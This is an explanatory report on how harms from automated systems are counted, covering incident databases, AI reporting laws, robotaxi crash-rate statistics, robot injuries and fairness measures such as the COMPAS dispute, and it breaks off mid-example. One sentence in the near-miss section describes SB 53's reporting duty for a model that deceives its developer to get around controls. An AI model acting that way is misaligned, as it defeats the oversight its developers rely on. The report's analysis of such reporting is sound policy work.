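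Abraham and colleagues also used California's mileage figures to estimate the rate of incidents per mile. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of press-reported incidents per month was roughly flat, while incidents per million automated miles fell slightly. They conclude that more driving, rather than worse driving, accounts for the number of incidents. The evidence for a fall is weak, because a slope at least that steep would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate had not changed. The calculation also divides incidents from several places by miles driven only in California.

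### Whether experts can still use the data

Abraham and colleagues suggest that press-based data can still be useful. They argue that a panel of industry experts could read the reports behind the counts and reach sound judgments, much as epidemiologists do when many cases of a disease go unrecorded.

Without using California's data, the researchers looked for turning points in the incident reports. They excluded the Tesla incidents, focused on California, and assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that incidents mainly follow the number of miles driven. They found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival as a serious competitor by June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. They say these events reveal two of the most important shifts in the mandatory reports.

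This test is weaker than it sounds. The nearest shifts their algorithm found in the mandatory data came six months before the June 2022 incident and two months before the dragging. The researchers already knew the industry's history, and no independent panel tried to repeat the exercise. Their assumption also decides in advance whether the cars are becoming more dangerous, which is the question a regulator would most want answered. Abraham and colleagues accept that the method found changes in deployment rather than in underlying risk, though this could still be useful to someone deciding where to send inspectors.

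The public may mistake a judgment for a measurement. In early 2026, a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Abraham and colleagues write that four days later, *The Guardian* called the post a study in the headline of a story on industrial-scale deepfake fraud.

### Why mandatory reports do not rank companies

A legal duty to report makes the recorded share of incidents, $p$, larger and steadier, but it does not make the records suitable for every purpose. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that people often compare companies using data that regulators collect to monitor an industry, although comparison requires much more than monitoring does.

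In California's disengagement reports, companies listed the occasions when a test car stopped driving itself or its human driver took over. A company that tests on quiet suburban roads will probably record fewer of these than one that tests in the centre of San Francisco. A company that tells its drivers to intervene early will record more, even if its cars are just as good. California's Department of Motor Vehicles says that the reports describe each company's activity and are not a comparison between companies.

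Crash reports avoid some of these problems, because a crash is easier to define than an intervention. But Lin and colleagues list several weaknesses in the crash reports that the US road-safety agency collects. Companies may submit information before anyone has verified it, several reports may describe the same crash, and the agency does not adjust the numbers for miles driven. Companies also differ in how much they can learn about a crash. A company whose cars transmit detailed data after every bump may look worse than one that learns of crashes only from customer complaints, because it reports more of them.

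Lin and colleagues recommend that anyone using incident data to compare systems first state what ability is being compared, which events count, how much exposure each system had, in what conditions, and how the records were produced. This is sensible advice, but outsiders often can't follow it because the operator usually holds the mileage and the logs. The operator is therefore usually best placed to make a fair comparison, but also tends to have an interest in the result.

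### What companies must report by law

The US road-safety agency's Standing General Order covers crashes involving either automated driving systems or driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise. The other main schemes cover AI more broadly but limit reporting to serious events.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, which include hiring software. California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Since its 2026 amendments, New York's RAISE Act has used California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

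| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | A harm that falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order | A qualifying crash with automated driving or driver assistance in use | Five days for the most serious crashes, since June 2025 | A driverless car blocks an ambulance without hitting anything |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | A billing program with one fixed rule accuses honest customers of theft |
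| SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | A user dies by suicide after months of talking to a chatbot |
| RAISE Act | The same events as SB 53 | 72 hours, as the governor announced on signing it in December 2025 | A hiring program ranks women too low |

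In March 2026 a Waymo taxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin, and the AI Incident Database recorded the incident. The database, which relies on press reports, therefore captures some harms better than crash reports do, even though it misses most collisions.

Article 73 covers the widest range of ordinary harms, but reports under it are unlikely to provide much data until the act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review. Even then, a developer can report only what it learns about. Rejected applicants, for example, can seldom tell a developer that its hiring program breaks equality law. Sidhu and colleagues similarly point out that companies' own monitoring may not detect harms spread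 thinly over many people.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act focus on catastrophic risks. SB 53 defines these as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. Most of the harms that courts have considered so far, including the deaths in the ChatGPT suits, fall far below that level. Developers could therefore file no reports under either law in a year with many chatbot-related deaths. Neither law would have required the Post Office to report false shortfalls, even if it had applied in Britain.

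### Reporting near misses

California's SB 53 requires developers to report one kind of event even if nobody has been harmed: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers only harm that has occurred, so it does not require a report if someone cuts the power just before a robot hits a colleague.

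The main argument for reporting near misses is that they are more common than accidents and often have the same causes. The blown fuses on the Therac-20 in Chicago were near misses, and an early report that traced them to the software error might have saved the patients in Tyler. Sidhu and colleagues point out that other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely used system for this.

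The first objection to requiring companies to report near misses is that they are hard to define. A driverless car brakes to avoid something many times a day, and most of those events show that it works. If companies had to report all of them, the few that revealed a fault would be hard to find. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty inside companies, where staff must already sort through large numbers of automated alerts. Automated monitoring is also incomplete. In a study they cite of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. People have less reason to complain about events that didn't harm them, so a larger share of near misses probably goes unnoticed.

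Companies also have good reason not to report near misses. If a robot nearly hits someone in March and injures a worker in June, a report of the March incident would be valuable evidence that the company could have foreseen the injury. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability, or giving them credit with regulators, if they disclose near misses voluntarily. That would probably produce more reports, but if the protection covered later injuries, the injured worker could lose evidence she needs. A narrower rule could protect the company only from penalties for the near miss itself and let her use the report in court, although companies would then disclose less.

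Since 1976, pilots and others in American aviation have been able to send confidential incident reports to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names before sharing what it learns. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty for it. NASA warns users not to use the number of reports to measure how often incidents occur, because reporting is voluntary and some people are more willing to report than others.

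## Injury rates of driverless cars and robots

Driverless taxis come closest of any automated system to having both a fairly complete injury count and a record of exposure. US operators must report crashes under the Standing General Order, and one of them, Waymo, also publishes its mileage.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, used both sources to compare Waymo with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, counted 64 crashes between 2021 and 2024 that involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel and that a person might have reported to the police. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver in that time. In the same areas, human drivers had 901,525 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles. Per million miles, the rates are:

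$$\frac{64}{49.96} = 1.28 \qquad\qquad \frac{901{,}525}{221{,}992} = 4.06$$

Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human benchmark. A human fleet would have had about 203 such crashes over the same distance.

Sixty-four is a small number, and the same cars with the same underlying risk could easily have had 55 crashes or 75. If crashes happen independently and at a constant rate, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root, which here is 8. The human count is so large that chance hardly affects it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is therefore approximately:

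$$0.32 \times e^{\pm 1.96/\sqrt{64}} = 0.25 \text{ to } 0.40$$

Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. This range does not account for mistakes in deciding which crashes to count.

Both rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. Waymo explains why with an example in which two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles driven. Comparing a driverless fleet's crashed-vehicle rate with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

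### From 1,692 reports to 64 crashes

Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report almost any contact, even a car scraping its underside while turning into a car park. Human drivers seldom call the police about that, so Teoh and colleagues had to limit the company reports to comparable crashes.

| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports from all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
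| After merging duplicates | 977 |
| After removing incidents off public roads, events that were not crashes, manual driving and two unusable descriptions | 736 |
| Serious enough that a reasonable person might have told the police | 159 |
| Of these, Waymo's | 89 |
| Waymo's with no human driver | 64 |

Many duplicates arose because two firms, such as Cruise and its owner General Motors, reported the same crash. The fourth stage removed the most incidents and required the most judgment. The three researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash without expensive sensors or a company name on the car. At least two had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases.

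The result depends heavily on this exclusion step. Before it, Waymo had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human benchmark. Of the 64 crashes that remained, the researchers were confident about 25, which they marked "yes", and marked the other 39 "maybe". The 25 alone would give a rate 88% below the benchmark, so including the "maybe" cases was the cautious choice. Federal records, which the researchers used as a rough check on their labels, mentioned police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the excluded ones.

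Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, has since applied a similar test, using a language model to judge the descriptions against a written version of the reasonable-person standard. The model marked 26.8% of a comparable set of crashes as "yes" or "maybe", compared with 21.6% for Teoh and colleagues. If Waymo's 64 crashes rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61% instead of 68%. The conclusion therefore holds under a somewhat stricter assessment, but both assessments relied on descriptions that the companies wrote, which Jang found can mislead. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other party, but the model, which read only the text, agreed in seven.

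### Differences between cities

The overall figure combines four cities with very different records. The intervals below use the same formula as before.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (approximate 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 0.24 (0.17–0.34) |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 0.65 (0.44–0.96) |
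| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 0.29 (0.13–0.64) |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 1.04 (0.26–4.1) |

Austin's result means very little, because one fewer crash would have halved the rate. In San Francisco, the human benchmark is probably too low, which would make Waymo's advantage look smaller than it was. The benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city itself, where streets are denser and crashes more frequent.

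Pooling cities can also create a false difference if one fleet drives more where crashes are rare. That did not happen here, since weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives about 192 expected crashes instead of 203, and Waymo's crashes are still 67% below that number.

### Underreporting, road type and empty cars

About half of all crashes, and a third of those with injuries, go unreported to the police. This makes the human benchmark too low, so Waymo looks worse in comparison. The reasonable-person test only partly corrects for this, because drivers often don't report crashes that a reasonable person would.

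The effect of road type is harder to judge. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways at the time, so Teoh and colleagues removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data, but the remaining roads still differed. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. At least a fifth of the human crashes happened where the limit was above 45 mph, and none of Waymo's did. Cars have more chances to hit something per mile on slow city streets, but the impacts are gentler. The mismatch may therefore make Waymo look worse in a comparison of all crashes and better in a comparison of serious injuries. Published data on human mileage are not detailed enough to settle this.

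Comparing injury rates clearly favours Waymo because some of its cars are empty, whereas a human-driven car always has someone inside. Of the 64 Waymos, 31 were empty. Six of those 31 crashes involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with passengers. Counting possible injuries for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate was about 75% lower. If its empty cars had been in injury crashes as often as its occupied ones, the reduction would have been about 66%. That adjustment is rough, because occupied cars may also take different routes at different times from empty ones. Jang, using data from several companies, attributes to empty cars about 42% of the difference in how often crashes injured someone.

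An empty car has no occupants to injure in a crash. This is a real benefit to the public, but it does not show how well the software drives. Teoh and colleagues add that the benefit could shrink or reverse if robotaxis increase traffic.

### Waymo's own studies

Waymo's researchers avoid most of the judgment in the IIHS study by comparing injuries and airbag deployments instead of asking which crashes a person would report. Their peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025. At intersections, crashes between vehicles that injured anyone were 96% less frequent than the human benchmark, with an interval of 87% to 99%. None of the 11 crash types was significantly more frequent.

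The company has since applied the same methods to much more driving. Its September 2026 release covers 271.3 million miles in five cities, to the end of June:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. An exact interval for a count of three gives a reduction of roughly 85% to 99%. The objection about empty cars applies less to the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

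The 82% reduction in injury crashes is close to the 81% in the IIHS study, but the two studies calculated their figures differently. Waymo counted every crash in which anyone alleged an injury, which made its own injury crash rate more than twice what it would be under the IIHS count. It also raised the human benchmark to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

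Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on the human benchmark used. Waymo weights human crash rates by where its cars drive within each city, which gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco. The IIHS figure for the wider area is 1.27, or about 1.9 when adjusted for underreporting in the same way. With that adjustment, the two sources agree almost exactly in Phoenix and Los Angeles. Measured against 1.9, Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be about 64% instead of 90%. Waymo's benchmark is probably more accurate because it describes the streets its cars use, and the company publishes the data needed to reproduce it. Still, the choice of benchmark affects the result enough to deserve an outside check.

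### What critics dispute

In January 2026, several researchers told Zipper (2026) that they remained unconvinced that robotaxis are safer than human drivers (*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, said he had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis and lacked the raw data. Asked about that complaint for The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, the journalist Timothy Lee could think of no obvious crash data that Waymo was withholding, but he agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis.

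The IIHS study, published that July, partly addresses Liu's objection. It still has some ties to Waymo, since it uses the company's mileage and crash descriptions, and two of its authors had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. However, the checklist is public, and federal regulators can investigate a company that hides crashes. Carol Flannagan, also of the University of Michigan, said in Waymo (2026) that the consistency across cities supported the company's conclusions.

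Software updates are a more lasting problem. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues that companies should restart the count after each major update, since a bad one could suddenly make the cars dangerous. Waymo pools all its versions because splitting the mileage by version would leave too few crashes in each group. Both points are sound. A pooled rate is an average over past versions, and the next version may be less safe.

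Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, examined how much an insurer should rely on a single city's crash record. Using 648 Waymo crashes in 116 million miles, the model gave each city's record a weight of between 0.12 and 0.46 and based the rest of the estimate on data from the whole fleet. For a new city with no record, an insurer has only the fleet data to use.

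Missy Cummings of George Mason University objects that the crash rates leave out the work of Waymo's remote staff, who advise the cars in confusing situations. Her objection matters more for judging the software's ability than for judging public safety, because the rates describe the cars and staff together, which is what people on the street encounter. It would become important for safety if Waymo cut the number of staff per car.

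Others think the average human driver is too easy a benchmark. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls being "safer than humans" better than nothing but still unacceptable. The average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and people in old cars. Insurance claims allow a somewhat harder test, a comparison with people driving recent models. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's bodily-injury claims were 92% below those of all drivers and 90% below those of people in recent models, so newer cars explain little of the gap. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

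### Who hits whom

Waymo's cars rarely run into other vehicles from behind. Teoh and colleagues counted 13 two-vehicle crashes in which a driverless Waymo was rear-ended and two in which the Waymo rear-ended the other vehicle. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 later crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

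A driverless car that is hit from behind may still be partly at fault, since braking for no reason or stopping in a bad place makes such crashes more likely. Understanding AI found a few such cases, including a Waymo that stopped just past a freeway entrance. But if unexpected braking were common, other drivers should hit Waymos from behind more often than they hit each other. Waymo's data shows 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169. This 48% reduction is much smaller than the 96% reduction at intersections, as one would expect when the other driver makes most of the mistakes.

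Jang's analysis of crash types covers every operator because it needs no mileage data. Jang compared the share of crashes that fell into each type for driverless cars and for a national sample of human drivers. Under every definition Jang tried, the share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was at most a little over half as large. This cannot show which group crashes more often, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

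The comparison also showed that the federal data can mislead. Waymo enters "none" as the driver of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. Towing is also a poor sign of severity. Companies often tow a driverless car because it cannot restart itself. They towed only their own car in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Counting every tow as a serious crash made serious reversing crashes look ten times as common among driverless cars as among human-driven ones. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the reversing crashes qualified as serious.

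### Why deaths need far more miles

Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be dangerous. If the true rate is $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of no fatal crash in $m$ miles is $e^{-\lambda m}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$e^{-\lambda m} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

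Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles of the IIHS study, which puts the upper bound on its fatal-crash rate at 6 per 100 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the result was compatible with Waymo having a rate nearly three times as high. Waymo would have needed about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to rule out a rate above the human one.

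Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that in January 2025 a speeding SUV caused a pile-up in San Francisco that killed one person and involved an empty Waymo stopped at a red light. In September 2025, a motorcyclist died in Tempe after he ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was then hit by another car. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the benchmark for human drivers also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count both deaths.

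Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by two deaths and got one death per 64 million miles, which is worse than the American average of one per 80 million. This repeats the error of comparing crashed vehicles with crashes, because a death in a two-car collision counts once in the national figure but goes on the record of both vehicles. The IIHS data gives a fairer benchmark of one fatal involvement per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three over the same distance.

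Two fatal crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers. The 95% interval for Waymo's rate at that point was 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles, which includes the human rate of 2.2. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crash involvements over the distance Waymo had driven by June 2026. Even if Waymo had still had only two, the upper bound would be 2.7, slightly above the human rate. There was another death in August, when a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026)).

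The distance needed to show that driverless cars have a lower death rate depends on how much safer they are. Measured against the national death rate, a fleet that halved the risk would need roughly 600 million miles for an even chance of showing an improvement, and one that cut it by a fifth would need about 6 billion. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. Waymo drove more than 4 million miles a week in mid-2026, and at that pace it would need another eight years to reach 2 billion. The company says it does not yet have enough mileage to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Its record on serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, but deaths may not fall along with injuries, for instance if robotaxi passengers wear seat belts less often.

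### Operators that publish no mileage

Waymo's results cannot be generalized to the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise's cars and 10 involving Zoox's, but could not calculate rates because neither company had published adequate mileage. Cruise had 41 such crashes with no driver in the car, most of them in San Francisco. If the roughly five million miles Cruise had driven by October 2023 were all driverless, a rough estimate of its rate is about 8 per million miles, well above the human rate in any of the four cities.

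Tesla removes most of the useful information from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened. In China, the operator Apollo Go says it has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but the government releases no crash data. A Berkeley researcher told Understanding AI that Chinese censors delete posts about accidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety wants US regulators to make every operator report its mileage. Waymo supports fuller reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), but legislation in Congress has stalled.

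### Robots at work

Injury data is much weaker for factory and warehouse robots than for driverless taxis, even though the robots have been in use far longer. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of workplace deaths for robot-related terms and found 41 deaths over 26 years. Most involved fixed robots, and in 78% of cases a robot moving under its own power struck the worker, often during maintenance.

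In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) found 77 non-fatal robot accidents in the severe-injury reports that employers sent to the US workplace-safety regulator from 2015 to 2022. Fixed robots caused 54 of them, mainly severing fingers or breaking bones in the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 and mostly broke legs and feet. Employers file these reports only for amputations, lost eyes and hospital admissions, and many states run their own systems outside the federal one, so 77 is a minimum.

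Compensation claims can include milder injuries. Ohio's claims records, for example, include cuts and strains that didn't require a hospital stay, though researchers have to rely on each claim's short description to tell whether a robot was involved. *Critical hazard factors in the risk assessments of industrial robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers a decade of Korean accidents in which robots injured their operators, 369 in all. This is far more than the American total. But Korean factories use many more robots per worker, and the American figure leaves out most injuries that did not require a hospital stay, so the counts cannot show which country's robots are safer.

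None of these collections has a suitable denominator for an injury rate. Sales figures give a rough idea of how many robots a country has, but a robot behind a locked fence is a danger only when someone goes inside. The relevant exposure is the time people spend within reach of a machine that could move, which employers do not record. Two hundred fenced robots whose enclosures technicians enter for an hour a month may create less exposure than five mobile robots that share an aisle with staff all day.

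Even an accurate injury rate would need to be compared with the rate when people do the same work. A robot that lifts crates may crush one worker's hand in ten years and prevent dozens of back injuries, but a search for robot accidents will find only the hand injury.

### Whether robots make work safer

Economists avoid this problem by comparing the total injury rate in places with more and fewer robots. *Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compares local labour markets across the United States. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure to robots, a typical difference between areas, was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers. In German data that followed individuals, a similar increase was associated with a 4% fall in the physical intensity of work and a 5% fall in disability.

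Injury rates probably fall because robots take over heavy and dangerous tasks. But they also fall if the people who did those tasks lose their jobs, since they can no longer be injured at work. The American areas with more robots also had more deaths related to drugs and alcohol and more mental health problems. Robots may therefore harm other people even if those who are still employed are injured less often.

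Amazon's warehouses show that robots can also raise injury rates without touching anyone. In many of them, robots carry shelves to workers who stand in one place and pick out items. *How Amazon hid its safety crisis* (Evans, 2020), an investigation for the news organisation Reveal, used internal records for 2016 to 2019 and found that serious injuries were more than 50% more frequent at warehouses with robots than at those without. Workers no longer walked miles each day, but the company expected them to pick several times as many items an hour. Most of the resulting strains would not appear in a count of robot accidents.

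Amazon disputes that its robots make work more dangerous. It reported that in 2022 its robotic sites had 15% fewer recordable injuries per hour worked than its other sites, and 18% fewer injuries that caused someone to miss work. The periods and the buildings differ. Sites without robots often handle bulky goods, which also cause injuries, so a simple comparison between the two groups cannot separate the effect of the robots from the effect of what people lift.

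Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, in *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, used statistical methods to isolate the effect of robots at Amazon's warehouses. They estimated that robots reduced severe injuries by about 40% and increased less severe ones by about 77%. At those rates, a warehouse that had 2 severe and 3 milder injuries per 100 workers would instead have 1.2 severe and 5.3 milder ones, raising its total from 5 to 6.5. Some of the disagreement over Amazon may therefore come from which injuries each side counts. The estimates also suggest that managers could keep much of the benefit by slowing the pace of work.

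### Surgical robots

Surgical robots are barely automated, because a surgeon steers the instruments from a console throughout. Their injury rates can be measured per operation. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues analysed 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received between 2000 and 2013. These included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions, such as burnt or broken pieces of an instrument falling into the patient.

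Robotic surgery had about 83 reported deaths and injuries per 100,000 procedures, based on estimates of how many operations took place, and this rate changed little over the years. The rate of deaths, injuries and operations that surgeons had to convert to another method was about twice as high in heart, chest, head and neck surgery as in gynaecology and urology. The true rates could be much higher, because hospitals fail to report many events. But a report of a death does not establish that the robot caused it, and some patients die in any kind of major surgery.

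Complication rates in robotic surgery need to be compared with those for the same operation without the robot. Surgeons can make this comparison by assigning patients at random, which taxi companies cannot do. Jayne, Pigazzi and colleagues (2017) did so in a trial of 471 patients with rectal cancer, comparing robotic surgery with ordinary keyhole surgery. Surgeons had to switch to an open operation in 8.1% of the robotic cases and 12.2% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance, and complications were about equally common in both groups.

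## Discrimination measured from records of decisions

Incident databases contain few cases of discrimination by hiring programs. Of the 148 incidents that Atherton lists for May to July 2026, five concern jobs, prices or profiling. But employers usually keep a record of every application and its result, so an auditor can count outcomes for whole groups, including people who never complained.

### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

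The simplest audit compares selection rates, the share of each group's applicants who get through. Suppose a program selects 48 of 120 women and 60 of 100 men:

$$\frac{48}{120} = 0.40 \qquad \frac{60}{100} = 0.60 \qquad \frac{0.40}{0.60} = 0.67$$

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence that a procedure disadvantages a group. This program's ratio is well below that threshold. If it had selected women at the same rate as men, it would have selected 24 more women.

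The ratio doesn't account for the number of applicants. With 220 applicants, chance would produce a gap this large only about 3 times in 1,000. If the program had selected 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap about half the time. A large employer that selects 9,000 of 20,000 women and 10,000 of 20,000 men passes with a ratio of 0.9, although chance could hardly explain a difference of 1,000. Auditors therefore usually report a significance test as well.

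Combining different jobs can also create a gap that exists in none of them. The totals in the first example could come from two vacancies:

| Job | Women selected | Men selected |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 30 of 100 (30%) | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Warehouse | 18 of 20 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Total | 48 of 120 (40%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |

Women and men have equal chances of getting each job, and the overall ratio is low only because more women applied for the job that was harder to get. Combining figures for different jobs can hide a real gap in the same way. Even figures for each job don't show why so few women applied to the warehouse, and the records leave out anyone the advertisement put off.

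A low ratio also doesn't show whether the rejected women were as well qualified as the men. An auditor can compare applicants with similar qualifications, but only using the qualifications on file, some of which may themselves be unfair requirements. Experiments with altered applications avoid this problem by changing only the applicant's apparent group.

A good ratio of selection rates can also be misleading. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) pointed out that a firm could select from two groups at equal rates but choose the best candidates from one and pick carelessly from the other. The second group would then do worse in the job, which would seem to justify choosing fewer of them next time. Detecting this requires data on what happened after the decision.

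### The COMPAS dispute

Courts in parts of the United States use software called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gives a score from 1 to 10, based on criminal records and a questionnaire that does not ask about race. For *Machine Bias* (2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, Angwin, Larson and colleagues obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They searched public records for new charges against these people over the next two years, and treated a score of 5 or more as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

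| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The base rate is the share of the whole group who reoffended, as measured by new charges. The false positive rate is the share that the software flagged among people who did not reoffend. It flagged 805 of the 1,795 black defendants who did not reoffend and 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who did not. The false negative rate is the share that the software failed to flag among people who did reoffend. ProPublica concluded that the software was biased, because black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to be flagged as white defendants who did not.

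The software's vendor, Northpointe, responded by citing the positive predictive value in the last row, which is the share of flagged people who went on to reoffend. This share was about the same for black and white defendants, and Northpointe argued that comparing it was the right test for someone deciding what to do about a score. The disagreement was not explained by an arithmetical error on either side.

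In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found a different mistake in ProPublica's analysis. ProPublica had kept some reoffenders whose scores were too recent for a full two-year follow-up, while excluding non-reoffenders with equally recent scores. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36% and also lowers the predictive values, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates.

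People may do no better than COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, gave volunteers recruited online short descriptions of 1,000 of the Broward defendants that left out their race. The volunteers' pooled judgments were right 67% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, and their false positive rates were 37% for black defendants and 27% for white ones. This gap was in the same direction as COMPAS's but somewhat smaller. Judges have more information than the volunteers had, so the study does not directly compare COMPAS with judges.

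### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides wanted conditions that usually cannot both hold. For a group of $N$ people, $p$ is the base rate, FPR is the false positive rate, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV is the positive predictive value.

Of the $N$ people, $pN$ reoffend, and the software flags a share $1-\text{FNR}$ of them. The other $(1-p)N$ do not reoffend, and the software flags a share FPR of those. Since PPV is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones must be $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$:

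$$\frac{(1-p)N \times \text{FPR}}{pN \times (1-\text{FNR})} = \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}$$

Rearranging gives:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first fraction differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.4 for both groups, and the base rates are 0.5 and 0.3:

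| Of 1,000 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend, and the software flagged them | 300 | 180 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Do not reoffend, but the software flagged them | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 0.40 | 120/700 = 0.17 |

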